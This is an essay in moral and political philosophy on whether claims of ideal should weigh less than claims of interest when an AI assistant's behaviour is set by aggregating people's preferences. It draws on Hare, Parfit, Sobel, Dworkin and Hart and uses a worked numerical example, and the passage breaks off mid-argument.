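# Whether claims of interest and claims of ideal should count differently when values are aggregated for AI

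## The two kinds of claim and why the difference matters for AI

People affected by a shared decision make two kinds of demand. Some are for things that would improve their own lives, such as a quieter street or cheaper medicine. Others are for changes that would bring the world closer to what they think is right, even if they never feel the effect, as when a vegetarian wants slaughterhouses closed in a country she will never visit. Moral and political philosophers have argued since at least the 1960s over whether the second kind should count as much as the first, and they still disagree. AI developers now face the same question. A company that offers one assistant to millions of people has to choose how it behaves, and those people want different things from it and often disapprove of what the others want.

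### The terms

A claim is a consideration on behalf of a particular person, or other being, that a collective decision has to take into account. The claimant need not voice it. An infant has claims, and on many views so does a dog. An interest claim is a claim that an outcome makes the claimant's own life better or worse. An ideal claim is a claim that an outcome realizes or violates the claimant's view of what is good or right, whether or not it affects the claimant's life. The vegetarian's claim is an ideal claim. A man who lives beside one of those slaughterhouses and wants it closed because the noise keeps him awake has an interest claim for the same outcome.

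Interest claims are about welfare, or well-being, which means how well a life goes for the one living it. Preferences are broader, since a preference is any ranking of one option above another, whatever the reason. The vegetarian and the sleepless neighbour have the same preference about the slaughterhouse, and a survey that recorded only which option people favoured would show the same answer for both.

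Aggregation means using a rule, such as majority voting or adding up gains and losses, to turn many people's claims, preferences or judgments into one decision or ranking. A rule that adds claims can also give each one a weight, which is a number the claim is multiplied by before it is added to the rest. A weight of 1 counts the claim in full, and a weight of 0 excludes it.

The weight on ideal claims is how much they count relative to equally strong claims of interest. It is easy to confuse with strength, which is how much of a claim a person has. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on AI alignment that draws on the philosopher John Broome, argues that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. Someone could accept Broome's principle and still wonder whether a strong conviction about other people's lives counts as much as an equally strong stake in one's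 own.

The last term, "alignment target", refers to the instructions, preferences, principles or values that developers intend an AI system to act on. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists "ideal preferences" among the possible targets, meaning the preferences a person would have if rational and informed. These can be confused with ideal claims, but they need not involve ideals. A woman who would switch to another contraceptive if she knew the side effects of her current one has an ideal preference, and the claim behind it is an interest claim. A man who objects to that contraceptive because he misunderstands how it works has an ideal claim, and he might give it up if he understood it correctly. But correcting everyone's preferences would not make ideal claims disappear. Gabriel notes, following David Hume, that full information and good reasoning about means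 are compatible with any end, so a perfectly informed person can still want strangers to live differently.

### Why a shared system forces a choice

An assistant that served one person could mostly follow that person's preferences. A shared assistant cannot follow everyone's, because they conflict. Whether it answers a question, refuses, or answers with a warning, it will suit some people's claims and go against others'. The developer can offer settings, or different defaults in different countries, but somebody still has to decide which settings exist. A developer who trains the assistant on people's preferences also has to decide how to weigh them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs and training adjusts the model towards those they favour. A developer who pools these comparisons and counts each one equally has already picked an aggregation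 rule, which gives a rater who prefers an answer because it helps her the same influence as a rater who prefers it because it fits his convictions.

According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), anyone who wants to add up preferences must either let a small set of actors decide how to weight and compare all of humanity's, or expect sharp conflict over how to do it. Compromise is not neutral, because a single moderate answer can hide separate clusters of judgments based on incompatible values, as *Justice After Identity* (2026) points out. *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) examines crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI, in which a written set of principles guides training. It concludes that where people reasonably disagree about morals, none of the three methods justifies a controversial output or gives it political legitimacy.

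Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue in *A Matter of Principle?* that the formula "helpful, honest and harmless" is incomplete because it gives too little guidance to AI systems that work across many domains. They propose treating alignment as the fair treatment of claims. For example, a developer who wants a harmless assistant still has to decide whether the assistant harms a stranger by doing something the stranger thinks is wrong.

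Counting ideal claims and excluding them both carry risks. Gabriel observes that people have preferences about others' conduct, including their sexuality and private behaviour, and that a system which counted these automatically could restrict other people's freedom or happiness. But Gabriel also suggests that a system considering only interests might overlook such things as the intrinsic value of the environment. Someone who wants a distant forest left standing for its own sake is making an ideal claim, so a system that ignored ideal claims would ignore her view along with preferences about other people's private behaviour.

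### Where the distinction comes from

R. M. Hare, a moral philosopher at Oxford, separated interests from ideals in his book *Freedom and Reason*. In the chapter *Toleration and Fanaticism* (1963), he wrote that morality in the broad sense includes both reconciling interests and pursuing ideals. He needed to keep them apart because his method of moral argument worked well for interests but not for ideals.

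On Hare's account, anyone who says "I ought to do this" accepts a universal rule that holds no matter who occupies which role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* retells his example of a man who could have his debtor imprisoned, but who also owes money to a third man. The first man can say "I will put him in prison" without contradicting himself. If he says "I ought to put him in prison", he accepts a rule under which his own creditor should imprison him too. Since he doesn't want to go to prison, he will probably take the judgment back.

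This argument depends entirely on what the man wants for himself. If he sincerely believes that debtors, himself included, deserve a hard time, swapping the roles changes nothing, and he is on the way to being what Hare called a fanatic. Norton (1977), in *Can Fanaticism Be Distinguished from Moral Idealism?*, traced the problem to a difference in form between interests and ideals. Universalizing is a real test for interests and desires because they are not universal by nature, but ideals pass it automatically because they already are.

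Hare later abandoned the separation. From 1972 he argued that an ideal has the practical force of a universal preference, and that its moral weight, like that of any other preference, depends on how many people hold it and how intensely.

Others drew similar distinctions. In *Social Morality and Individual Ideal*, P. F. Strawson had described a region of evaluation that governs some of people's most important choices and in which incompatible statements can all be true. He doubted whether it belonged to morality at all. The political theorist Brian Barry, who came to the subject from public policy, separated "want-regarding" from "ideal-regarding" principles in *Political Argument* (1965), and the pair became standard vocabulary in political philosophy. A want-regarding argument takes people's wants as given and supports policies that satisfy them as far as possible, perhaps within some rule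 about distribution. An ideal-regarding argument rests on the claim that some state of society is desirable regardless of what people want.

In *Brian Michael Barry*, a memoir for the British Academy, Weale (2010) uses race to illustrate the contrast. A principle of non-discrimination is want-regarding, because it requires that skin colour not affect people's chances of getting what they want. The view that racial integration is desirable in itself is ideal-regarding. The two policies may often go together, but if everyone has equal chances and most people still choose to live among their own group, the principle of non-discrimination is satisfied and the ideal of integration is not. Weale also connects the distinction to one drawn by the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick between utilitarian morality, which judges acts by the happiness they produce, and intuitional morality, which holds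 that people can recognize some acts as right or wrong without calculating happiness.

Hare's distinction resembles Barry's, but Hare divided the grounds on which a person may judge that something ought to happen, whereas Barry divided the principles by which anyone may assess a policy. A man who wants nobody to use contraception has an ideal in Hare's terms but, so far, only a want in Barry's. On the definition just given, a planner could add his want to everybody else's and her reasoning would still be want-regarding. It would become ideal-regarding once she held that contraception is bad whatever people want.

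Wants are not quite the same as interests, either. A smoker wants the next cigarette, but getting it may make his life go worse. An ideal claim, as defined above, is therefore closer to Hare's notion than to Barry's, because it belongs to the person who holds the ideal, and a decision-maker can recognize the claim without sharing the ideal. But this definition also shares the problem with Hare's distinction. Berki (1974), in *Interests and Moral Ideals*, agreed that one ought to draw distinctions of this kind but called Hare's dichotomy "rigid and uncompromising" and denied that it was tenable.

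### An example with numbers

Suppose a company has to decide whether its widely used assistant will answer adults' questions about contraception. Ten users would each gain 8 units of welfare if it did. Ninety other people think it wrong for the assistant to give such answers, and each has an ideal claim of 2 units against it. The ninety will never see the answers, and their lives will go equally well either way.

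These units are assumed rather than measured, and there is no agreed way to put a gain in welfare and an offended conviction on one scale. They only illustrate how the result depends on the weight.

If every claim counts in full, the interests total 10 × 8 = 80 and the ideals total 90 × 2 = 180, so the assistant declines to answer. If ideal claims are instead given a weight *w*, the two sides balance when 80 = 180 × *w*, or *w* = 4/9 (about 0.44). At any lower weight, the interests outweigh the ideals and the assistant answers.

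| Weight on ideal claims | Total for answering | Total against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 180 | declines |
| 1/2 | 80 | 90 | declines |
| 4/9 | 80 | 80 | tie |
| 1/4 | 80 | 45 | answers |
| 0 | 80 | 0 | answers |

A developer who thinks only that ideals should count for "somewhat less" does not yet know what to do, because halving the weight of ideals does not change the decision.

The threshold of 4/9 belongs to these particular numbers. At a weight of 1/4 each objector still adds half a unit, so 160 objectors would produce a tie and one more would tip the decision back to refusal. Any weight above zero has this property: enough people with a mild objection will outweigh a few people with a lot at stake. Only a weight of exactly 0 makes their number irrelevant. (The rule here is plain addition. If the company counted heads and ignored strength, the ten would do worse, and the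 weight on ideals would have to fall below 1/9 before they won.)

Ideal claims can also support both sides. If fifty more people believe, at 2 units each, that adults ought to be able to get this kind of information, but have no use for it themselves, the total for answering rises to 180 at full weight and the decision is a tie. A lower weight on ideals shrinks the fifty people's claims in the same proportion as the ninety's. It favours answering in this example because the ideal claims for refusing have the larger total, and it would favour refusing if the ideal claims for answering did.

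### The possible answers

The positions that people take on the general question come down to five, and each handles the ninety objectors differently.

- An ideal claim gets full weight, so that it counts for as much as an interest claim of the same strength and the assistant declines to answer.
- An ideal claim gets a reduced weight, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the assistant answers only if that weight is below 4/9.
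- Ideal claims stay out of the total altogether, which leaves the welfare of the ten users to decide the matter.
- An ideal claim serves as evidence, in that the ninety people's conviction adds nothing to the total but gives the developer some reason, strong or weak, to think that answering really is wrong.
- Different questions go to separate procedures, so that each adult might decide what to ask the assistant about contraception, while a public vote settles matters on which everyone has to live with the same result.

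## Where the line between an interest and an ideal falls

Most of these answers require someone to tell interest claims from ideal claims. The contraception example made that easy by stipulating that the ninety objectors' lives would go equally well whatever the assistant did. Whether this can be true of people who care about the outcome depends on what makes a life go well, which philosophers disagree about. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted their theories into three kinds. Hedonists hold that the best life for a person is the happiest one. Desire theorists say it is the life that best fulfils the person's desires. Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them.

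### Hedonism and the objective list

Hedonism gives the clearest line between an interest and an ideal. On its simplest version, as Sobel (1998) explains in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, only pleasant sensations in a person's own consciousness add to her well-being. So a vegetarian who wants distant slaughterhouses closed gains nothing from the closure itself. If she reads about it and is delighted, the delight benefits her, and a false report would benefit her just as much. Hedonists can accept that she cares about the animals for their own sake while denying that the animals' fate is part of her welfare.

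Philosophers disagree about what pleasure is. Parfit pointed out that quenching a thirst and reading a tragedy have no feeling in common, and suggested that an experience is pleasant if the person having it wants it. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to confused euphoria, and on this view the torment was the better state of mind for him. But whether hedonists define pleasure as a distinct feeling or as an experience the person wants, their theory implies that events that never affect a person's experience cannot be good or bad for her.

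Hedonism is usually rejected because it implies that a man whose friends deceive him all his life is not harmed by the deception if he never finds out. An objective list theorist can put deception on the list of bad things, so the line between interests and ideals depends on what the list includes. Parfit's sample list of goods includes moral goodness, so a woman who refuses a bribe on principle may lose money and still have the better life. Part of what her ideal demands of her is then in her interest. Her claim that strangers should refuse bribes is not a claim of interest on these grounds, because their moral goodness would improve their lives rather than hers.

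### When every desire counts

The simplest desire theory, which Parfit called the Unrestricted Theory, has no line between interests and ideals, because it implies that a person's life goes better whenever anything she wants happens. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit ever hearing of it. The Unrestricted Theory implies that this recovery improves Parfit's life, which he found implausible enough to reject the theory.

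Philosophers know the example as the stranger on the train, though Heathwood notes in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best"* that the train comes from an earlier chapter of Parfit's book. The example works because a desire is fulfilled when the wanted thing happens, even if the person has no feeling of fulfilment.

Under the Unrestricted Theory, a refusal is good for the ninety objectors because they want the assistant to refuse. The stipulation about their lives is then false, and their 180 units are claims of interest. A lower weight on ideals would have no claims to apply to, so anyone who thinks ideals should count for less has to reject this theory first.

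Mark Overvold's *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice* (1980) makes a more general argument against theories of this kind, which identify a person's self-interest with what the person most wants to do, all things considered. In his best-known case, a father wants above all to send his four sons to an expensive college. The father's only real asset is a life insurance policy, so he kills himself and makes it look like an accident, and the sons go on to happy lives. He seems to have sacrificed himself, but these accounts imply that he sacrificed nothing, because he did what he most wanted and therefore what was best for him.

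Sobel turned this into a dilemma. An "inclusive" account of well-being treats every preference as bearing on the welfare of the person who has it, while an "exclusive" account leaves some preferences out.

1. Suppose that an inclusive account is true, so that whatever a well-informed person prefers, all things considered, is better for her.
2. People who act freely and know the facts do what they most prefer.
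3. So people who act freely and know the facts do what is best for themselves.
4. Self-sacrifice means deliberately choosing what makes one's own life go less well.
5. So self-sacrifice is impossible.
6. But people do sacrifice themselves, so inclusive accounts are false.
7. Some preferences therefore lie outside welfare, and anyone who wants to promote welfare needs a principle for picking them out.

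(In the second half, Sobel asks why the preferences inside welfare should be the ones that matter morally, and proposes letting each person decide which of her concerns get weight.)

Inclusive accounts also treat fair-minded people badly, as Sobel shows with an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Iago and Desdemona are to share a cake. Iago wants all of it. Desdemona would eat it all too if what she left would go to waste, but she prefers an even split because she thinks it is fair. If an arbitrator treats both preferences as measures of welfare and splits the difference, Iago gets three quarters. If Desdemona accepts this as the moral way to decide, she now prefers that Iago have three quarters. The arbitrator splits the difference again, and her share drops from a quarter to an eighth, then to a sixteenth, and keeps shrinking towards nothing. Kenneth Arrow, a founder of social choice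 theory, conceded in reply to Gibbard that "penalizing altruists hardly seems reasonable", but had no settled alternative. So counting a person's ideals as part of her welfare can leave her worse off.

The argument's first premise is weak. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, argues that it fits only desire theories that rank whole lives by how much the person wants each one at the moment of choice. A desire theorist can instead add up the satisfied and frustrated desires within each life. The father's longer life might contain decades of satisfied desires, against a handful in the short one. The longer life would then be better for him even though he prefers the shorter one, so choosing the shorter one would be a real sacrifice. Heathwood treats briefer sacrifices the same way. Alice spends Friday night at a soup kitchen because she thinks it right, although she badly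 wants to go dancing. What she gave up depends on the desires she would have had at the disco, such as wanting to hear the next song, not on how much she wants to be there while she is serving soup.

This reply seems right, and it means that a desire theorist can allow for self-sacrifice without excluding any desires. But it does not restore the line between interests and ideals, because on Heathwood's version every satisfied desire still adds something to a life, including Parfit's desire that the stranger recover. Whether people can sacrifice themselves is a separate question from whether everything they want is good for them, and the example of the stranger is better evidence on the second. So Sobel's last step still holds for anyone who shares Parfit's reaction to that example.

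### Which desires to leave out

Sobel argues that we can't identify a person's welfare just by setting aside her moral preferences, because some of the remaining preferences aren't about her welfare either. People who identify with a nation, a religion or a team can want it to succeed far beyond any benefit to themselves, and this wish needn't be moral. Sobel also imagines developing a preference to maximize the well-being of everyone named David. That preference wouldn't be moral, and satisfying it would have no direct connection to Sobel's own well-being.

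Overvold proposed that a desire counts towards a person's welfare only if what she wants could not logically happen at a given time unless she existed at that time. The stranger can recover without Parfit existing, so that desire doesn't count. A husband's desire that his wife be happy seems to pass, because nobody can have a wife without existing. Overvold therefore added that the person must have the desire because of her own essential involvement in what she wants. The husband's desire to cause his wife's happiness, or to be there to see it, then counts towards his welfare, but his desire that she simply be happy does not.

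Sobel thinks this test lets in too much and may also keep out too much. The resolution "I will keep my promise" involves the person who makes it, yet people usually regard keeping a promise as a duty, not as a benefit to themselves. And someone may care deeply that others manage her estate well after her death, and it isn't obvious that this has nothing to do with how her life went. Richard Brandt, who had once defended the desire theory, came to accept Overvold's point about self-sacrifice. But in *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, he too found the proposed restriction counterintuitive, and he gave up the theory altogether.

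Parfit's Success Theory counts only desires about one's own life. He tested it on an exile who can never learn what becomes of his children. If the exile merely wants their lives to go well, and an avalanche kills one of them, his own life is no worse. Parfit held that wanting to live the life of someone whose children do well is still just a desire about the children. Now suppose the exile worked hard to be a good parent, and his children's lives go badly partly because of mistakes he made. One gets an education that leaves him unemployable, and another becomes a petty thief. The exile has failed at something he wanted to do well, so on the Success Theory his life has gone worse, even though he will never know. The same is true if the failures come after his death.

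Sports fans pose a problem for both restrictions. Heathwood argues in the guide to Parfit that when a lifelong supporter's team wins, something good has happened in her life, even though her desire was about the team. He adds that the general problem of remote desires still has no accepted solution.

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes two ways of wanting something. Desire in the merely behavioural sense is a disposition to try to get a thing, while genuine attraction involves enthusiasm and finding the thing appealing. Heathwood proposes that only attraction counts towards welfare. In one example, two friends both badly want the last slice of pizza, and one lies that she is full and lets the other have it. She wanted to give up the slice in the behavioural sense, since she chose to, but she was attracted to the slice itself, so she made a small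 but real sacrifice.

On this theory, a person's ideals can fall on either side of the line. Heathwood accepts that people's lives can go worse when their values are not realized, provided they care about those values in the right way and don't just coolly subscribe to them. Two people who object to contraception might give the same answer in a survey, one purely on principle and the other wholeheartedly, and only the second would have an interest at stake. The theory is hard to apply because choices reveal behavioural desire, and people can choose things that don't attract them. The pairwise comparisons that raters make in RLHF are choices, so they will not show which kind of desire lay behind them. The theory also seems to bring back the problem of Parfit's stranger, at least if Parfit was attracted to the stranger's recovery.

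### Sympathy and commitment

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen drew a related distinction between sympathy and commitment in his essay "Rational Fools" (1977). A person has sympathy when concern for others directly affects her own welfare, as when knowing that others are being tortured makes her sick. She has commitment if this knowledge doesn't make her feel worse off, but she thinks the torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it. Sympathy therefore gives rise to an interest claim, and commitment to an ideal claim.

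Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, traces how Sen refined his concept of commitment. Sen first defined it as choosing an act that one believes will bring less personal welfare than an available alternative. He then widened it to include choices that are best for the chooser, provided that this isn't her reason. She must have been willing to choose the same thing even if she had expected it not to be best for her. A woman who joins a campaign against torture and enjoys the meetings is still acting from commitment if she would have gone even without enjoying them. Peacock concludes that a committed choice can have any effect on the chooser's welfare, because commitment depends on the reason for the choice.

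So one person can have both kinds of claim about the same event, and having an interest doesn't show that the ideal was really self-interest. Sobel doubts that the two can be separated as neatly as Sen suggests, since being pained by another's pain is often already a moral response. That seems true of most people who hate torture. But it only explains where the pain comes from, and we can still distinguish the pain from the judgment that torture is wrong.

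### Two distinctions that people run together

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what one does or gets oneself, from external preferences, about what other people do or get. This differs from the distinction between interests and ideals, since either kind of preference can express an interest or an ideal.

| | Personal | External |
|---|---|---|
| **Interest** | My health | My child's health |
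| **Ideal** | Living by my own faith | Others living by my faith |

The confusion persists because the examples people argue about tend to come from the top left and the bottom right. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, describe a Mr A who doesn't want to read a certain book and wants even more strongly for Ms B not to read it. His wish about Ms B is external. Whether it is also an ideal depends on facts they leave out, such as whether he thinks the book is wicked or is afraid that she will recognize him in it.

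The difference matters in the other two cells. A rule that excluded external preferences would drop a mother's claim that her child should be healthy but keep a believer's claim to live by his own faith. A rule that excluded ideals would do the reverse. So Dworkin's argument for discounting external preferences does not, as it stands, justify discounting ideals.

Both of these cells are open to dispute. A hedonist would say the mother's interest is in her own worry and relief, and that the child's health is the child's interest. On the Success Theory, she has an interest in succeeding as a parent. If others prevent a man from living by his faith, his life usually goes worse, so an interest claim supports his ideal claim. This may be part of why freedom of conscience gets stronger protection than the wish to convert the neighbours.

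### When an ideal hurts

People can suffer from knowing what others do in private. Suppose that each of the ninety objectors feels one unit of distress on learning that strangers get the assistant's answers about contraception. Even if the company gives ideals a weight of 0, this distress still counts as a loss of welfare. The total of 90 outweighs the ten users' 80, so the assistant declines to answer. Excluding ideals therefore protects the ten users only if the objectors feel no more than 8/9 of a unit of distress each.

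*A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) quotes a case from Bernard Williams in which a majority is so prejudiced against a minority that it finds "even the knowledge of its presence" very disagreeable. A utilitarian who adds up everyone's experiences might well have to approve a proposal to remove the minority, especially if the minority is small and the prejudice severe. Williams asked whether the majority's unpleasant experiences should count at all.

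R. M. Hare, who by then counted ideals along with all other preferences, replied that such cases are unrealistic. He conceded that a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews ought to be satisfied if it were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering involved, but thought it obvious that no actual Nazi's desire was that intense. Chang answers that the desire need not be so intense if a large enough majority shares it, just as enough mild objectors would suffice in the contraception example. Hare could apparently reply only that no actual majority has ever been that large.

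Someone who is distressed when their ideal is frustrated still has the ideal, but also gains a second claim, an interest in relief from the distress. One way to separate the two is to ask what would satisfy each. If the company falsely told the ninety that the assistant refuses these questions, they would feel better, but they would be furious if they found out, because they wanted the assistant to refuse. The two claims can also differ in strength, since a calm person may feel no distress over a deep conviction, and an excitable person may suffer over a prohibition he only half believes in.

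If the distress counts in full, people who are easily upset get more say than calm people over how others live, whatever the merits of their views. People also gain a reason to dwell on their distress or exaggerate it. A decision-maker who wants to avoid this has to give some suffering less than its full weight. The economist James Mirrlees, whose proposal Sen and Williams discuss, was willing to ignore some of these effects where the person "could just decide not to be unhappy" about what another reads. This may be reasonable for Mr A and his book, but it is less convincing for someone who was brought up to find a practice horrifying and cannot simply decide to stop being distressed by it.

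A theory of welfare can't justify the discount either, because distress is bad for the person who feels it, whatever its source. Sen compared a government that redistributes wealth from a richer person to a poorer one with a government that lets the poorer person torture the richer one for pleasure. He stipulated that each person ends up with the same level of welfare in both cases. Anyone who thinks the torture is worse therefore has to consider something besides welfare, such as the source of the pleasure. Similarly, the majority's distress in Williams's case is correctly classified as an interest, so anyone who would disregard it needs a moral argument about that kind of distress.

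### Projects, places and cultures

Suppose a woman gives up her career to campaign for closing slaughterhouses, and after thirty years she fails. A man who once signed her petition holds the same ideal. According to the Success Theory, the failure makes her life go worse but not his, because she wanted to succeed in something she did. Her interest is narrower than her ideal. If an epidemic closed the slaughterhouses the year after she gave up the campaign, her ideal would be realized, but her project would still have failed. Her interest comes from what she put into the campaign, so someone who had spent thirty years campaigning to keep the slaughterhouses open would have the same kind of interest.

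If a developer knocks down a shrine, a pilgrim who went there every year has lost something from her own life on any theory that gives weight to what she did and felt there. Another believer, who lives on a different continent and has never visited, grieves at the news. A hedonist counts his grief, and so can a desire theorist who counts attraction, but Overvold's test excludes his desire that the shrine should stand, since it could have stood even if he had never existed. A third believer never hears of the demolition, so she has lost nothing according to the hedonist, though she may have lost a good deal on the attraction theory.

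Sobel asks whether you would rather save 10,000 acres of rain forest or get an important boost to your career, and observes that a person could prefer the forest without its being better for her, which is the common-sense view. Yet many people also agree with Heathwood that a fan benefits when her team wins. If the win is good for her because she wholeheartedly desires it, it is hard to see why someone who desires a forest's survival just as wholeheartedly would not benefit too. One could deny that either person benefits, or try to find a difference between them, perhaps that the fan watches the match. Otherwise, at least some people who want the forest to survive for its own sake also have an interest in its survival.

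The survival of a culture is the most mixed case. An old man who speaks a dying language wants people to talk to, which is plainly an interest. He has taught the language to his grandchildren and wants that effort to succeed. Parfit would count this wish as an interest too, but Overvold would not if the success came only after the man's death. The man also wants the language to survive no matter who speaks it. This wish may be an ideal, or it may be the kind of group loyalty that Sobel thinks fits neither category.

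For mixtures like this, Sobel describes a method that fits Overvold's test and that the philosopher Thomas Carson summed up as subtraction. We take how much the man cares about causing or witnessing the language's survival and subtract how much he cares that it survives at all. Suppose he would give up ten evenings a month to keep it alive somewhere out of his sight, and fourteen to keep it alive in his own village. Then four evenings' worth of his claim is interest and ten is ideal. Few people could give such figures for themselves with any confidence. The method also assumes that caring about a thing for its own sake never benefits the person who cares, and the football fan seems to be a counterexample.

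### Whether a vague line can bear weight

Borderline cases alone are no reason to abandon the distinction between interests and ideals, because some cases are clear. A person's own health is an interest under any plausible theory. Suppose, by contrast, that someone mildly disapproves of a kind of act, never learns that a stranger has done it, and has no project of preventing it. Their disapproval expresses an ideal, unless one accepts the Unrestricted Theory or something close to it.

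More of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between theories. A hedonist and a success theorist can both be clear about the exile whose children fail without his knowing, but they will give opposite answers about whether this harms him. Examining the case more closely won't settle the disagreement. Anyone classifying claims can apply one theory of welfare to everyone, including those who reject it, or can rely on the classifications that most of the theories share and treat the rest as doubtful. The second approach is safer, but it leaves many claims in doubt, including some of the ones people care about most.

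Doubt about where the line falls matters less if ideals are moderately discounted than if they are excluded. Suppose the company treats the ninety objections as pure ideals, but a tenth of each is really interest, because some objectors have organized their lives around this cause. Then 18 of the 180 units are misclassified. The company undercounts the objectors by 9 units if ideals have a weight of 1/2, and by all 18 if the weight is 0. At a weight of 0, the error wouldn't change the decision, because 18 is far below 80, but it could if the totals were closer.

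A rule can also split a mixed claim instead of classifying it as a whole, counting in full the part that concerns the claimant's own life and discounting the rest. This requires rough judgments, and people who know the rule will be tempted to describe their ideals as if their own lives would be ruined. Others can check whether a person has to live with the result and whether she worked for the cause for years before anyone asked her opinion, so those answers are harder to fake. Only she can say whether she would mind just as much if she never found out. If ideals are to get zero weight, it is sensible to apply that weight only where all three answers support the same classification.

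## Arguments for giving ideals less weight

Discounting a claim because it expresses only an ideal requires a further reason. The ninety people who object to the assistant's answers about contraception care what it does, and counting everything each person cares about looks like a simple way to treat people equally. The best-known arguments against counting everything come from Dworkin, Hare, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon and the economist John Harsanyi. All four were responding to utilitarianism, and Hare and Harsanyi were utilitarians themselves. They wanted to exclude different things, from a neighbour's admiration for athletes to a Nazi's hatred of Jews, so one of these arguments can succeed and still leave most ideals in the total.

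### Double counting

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Dworkin argued that counting external preferences is unfair even when they are kind. His example was a town's choice between a swimming pool and a theatre. Suppose nine people vote. Three want a pool to swim in, and four want a theatre to go to. The other two would use neither, but they admire athletes and vote for the pool, which wins by 5 to 4.

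1. A fair procedure gives each person's wishes the same weight.
2. The three swimmers have five votes behind their wish for a pool, because two other people want them to have it. The four theatregoers have only their own four.
3. So each swimmer's wish has more weight than each theatregoer's.
4. A fair procedure therefore leaves out the two admirers, and the theatre wins by 4 to 3.

Dworkin called the admirers' contribution a form of double counting. The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy, in its entry *Preference*, illustrates his rule with money. Each person's wish to be rich counts, but one person's wish that another be poor does not.

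The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979; reprinted in Nino's *Rights*, 1992) that double counting would mean giving a Brahmin two votes and an Untouchable one. In the vote on the pool, nine people cast nine votes, so nobody is counted twice. People are treated unequally only when two of those votes are thrown out, which Hart called "undercounting" and thought presumably just as bad as double counting.

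Hart added that the charge of double counting makes even less sense when the external preference is hostile. Suppose the only question is whether to allow a theatre, and two people vote no because they think plays are immoral. They are not adding weight to anyone else's wish, so nothing is counted twice. He also recalled the 1967 reform of England's law on homosexuality, when the preferences of liberal heterosexuals, who had nothing to gain, may well have tipped the balance. Dworkin's rule would have excluded their preferences along with those of heterosexuals who wanted to keep the ban. Hart saw no ground for the losing side to complain that the procedure had treated them as less than equals.

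Hart is right about the arithmetic, but Dworkin's complaint is still partly right. Suppose a hospital has one bed left and two equally sick patients. One has twenty friends who want her to recover, and the other has nobody. If the hospital adds the friends' wishes to the patients' own, the first patient gets the bed because she is popular. Nobody has voted twice, but this still seems unfair, because only one recovery is at stake either way. (The friends' grief would be a loss in their own lives, so the hospital would need a further argument to ignore it.) It is less clear that the town wrongs its theatregoers by listening to two residents who like sport, because those residents are expressing a view about what kind of town to live in, and it is their town too.

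Dworkin's rule also treats some cases oddly. As Hart explains it, the rule excludes a white man's wish for all-white company because it depends on a prejudice against black people. But it counts a white applicant's wish to keep black applicants out of law school if he only wants a better chance of a place. Hart concluded that the objectionable preferences are wrong because of their content, such as contempt or the denial of someone's liberty, and not because being about other people is in itself a fault.

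### Dworkin's second version

In his essay *Do We Have a Right to Pornography?*, Dworkin based the argument on a contradiction instead. His new example was a woman called Sarah, whose admirers believe her preferences should count twice as much as anybody else's.

1. Utilitarians count everyone's preferences equally because they hold that everyone has equal standing.
2. Sarah's admirers deny this, and they want her to get more than equal treatment would give her.
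3. If utilitarians add the admirers' preferences to the total, Sarah may get more than equal treatment would give her.
4. Utilitarians would then be giving effect to a view that their own theory implies is false, so they should leave these preferences out.

Suppose Sarah and Tom both want the same allotment, and it is worth 5 units to her and 7 to him, so Tom should get it. Three neighbours who think Sarah deserves double weight then add 1 unit each to her side, and she wins by 8 to 7. She would also have won, by 10 to 7, if the town had doubled her claim. Counting the neighbours' ideals therefore produces the result their theory recommends, even though the town rejects that theory.

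According to *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994), a paper in the journal *Utilitas*, it is not clear that counting such preferences involves utilitarians in a contradiction. Its example is a Nazi who wants his theory of justice put into practice. If enough people shared his preference, the utilitarian justification for adopting the theory would be that so many people wanted it. The Nazi believes his theory is true whatever people want, so he would think it had won for the wrong reason.

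This answer seems correct as a point of logic. An election official who counts ballots for a party that wants to abolish elections is not endorsing the party. But the answer will not comfort the Nazi's victims, and a utilitarian who values equal standing has good reason to stop people from using the count to destroy that standing. Dworkin's second version therefore works better as a defence of the procedure than as a proof that some preferences contradict it.

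On either reading, it excludes much less than the first version did. The two people who admire athletes have no theory about whose preferences matter more, and neither do the objectors who think contraception is wrong for everybody, themselves included. Hart had already argued that a majority can overrule people whose views it considers mistaken or sinful while regarding them as equals, and may even do so out of concern for them. Those who lose need only conclude that too few people shared their view this time.

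Dworkin wanted to protect people from more than this. He thought nobody should lose a liberty merely because others consider her way of life wrong, and he called this a right to moral independence. The principle is attractive but requires another premise, perhaps about autonomy. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* notes that the philosopher Joel Feinberg ended up relying on autonomy to defend excluding moralistic preferences.

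Hart thought that some liberties are "too precious to be put at the mercy of numbers". He meant any numbers, whether people oppose a liberty because of their ideals or their interests. For example, people may want to suppress free speech because it threatens their prosperity or security. Giving ideals less weight therefore cannot be relied on to protect a liberty.

### Malice and laundered preferences

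Harsanyi made a narrower proposal in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), which Sen and Williams reprinted. He would first correct people's preferences to remove the effects of ignorance, faulty reasoning and passing emotion. He would then exclude preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even if they survived the correction.

1. People's moral commitments to one another rest on general goodwill and sympathy.
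2. Goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of ill will.
3. So a total that tells people what they owe one another should leave out what anyone wants from ill will.

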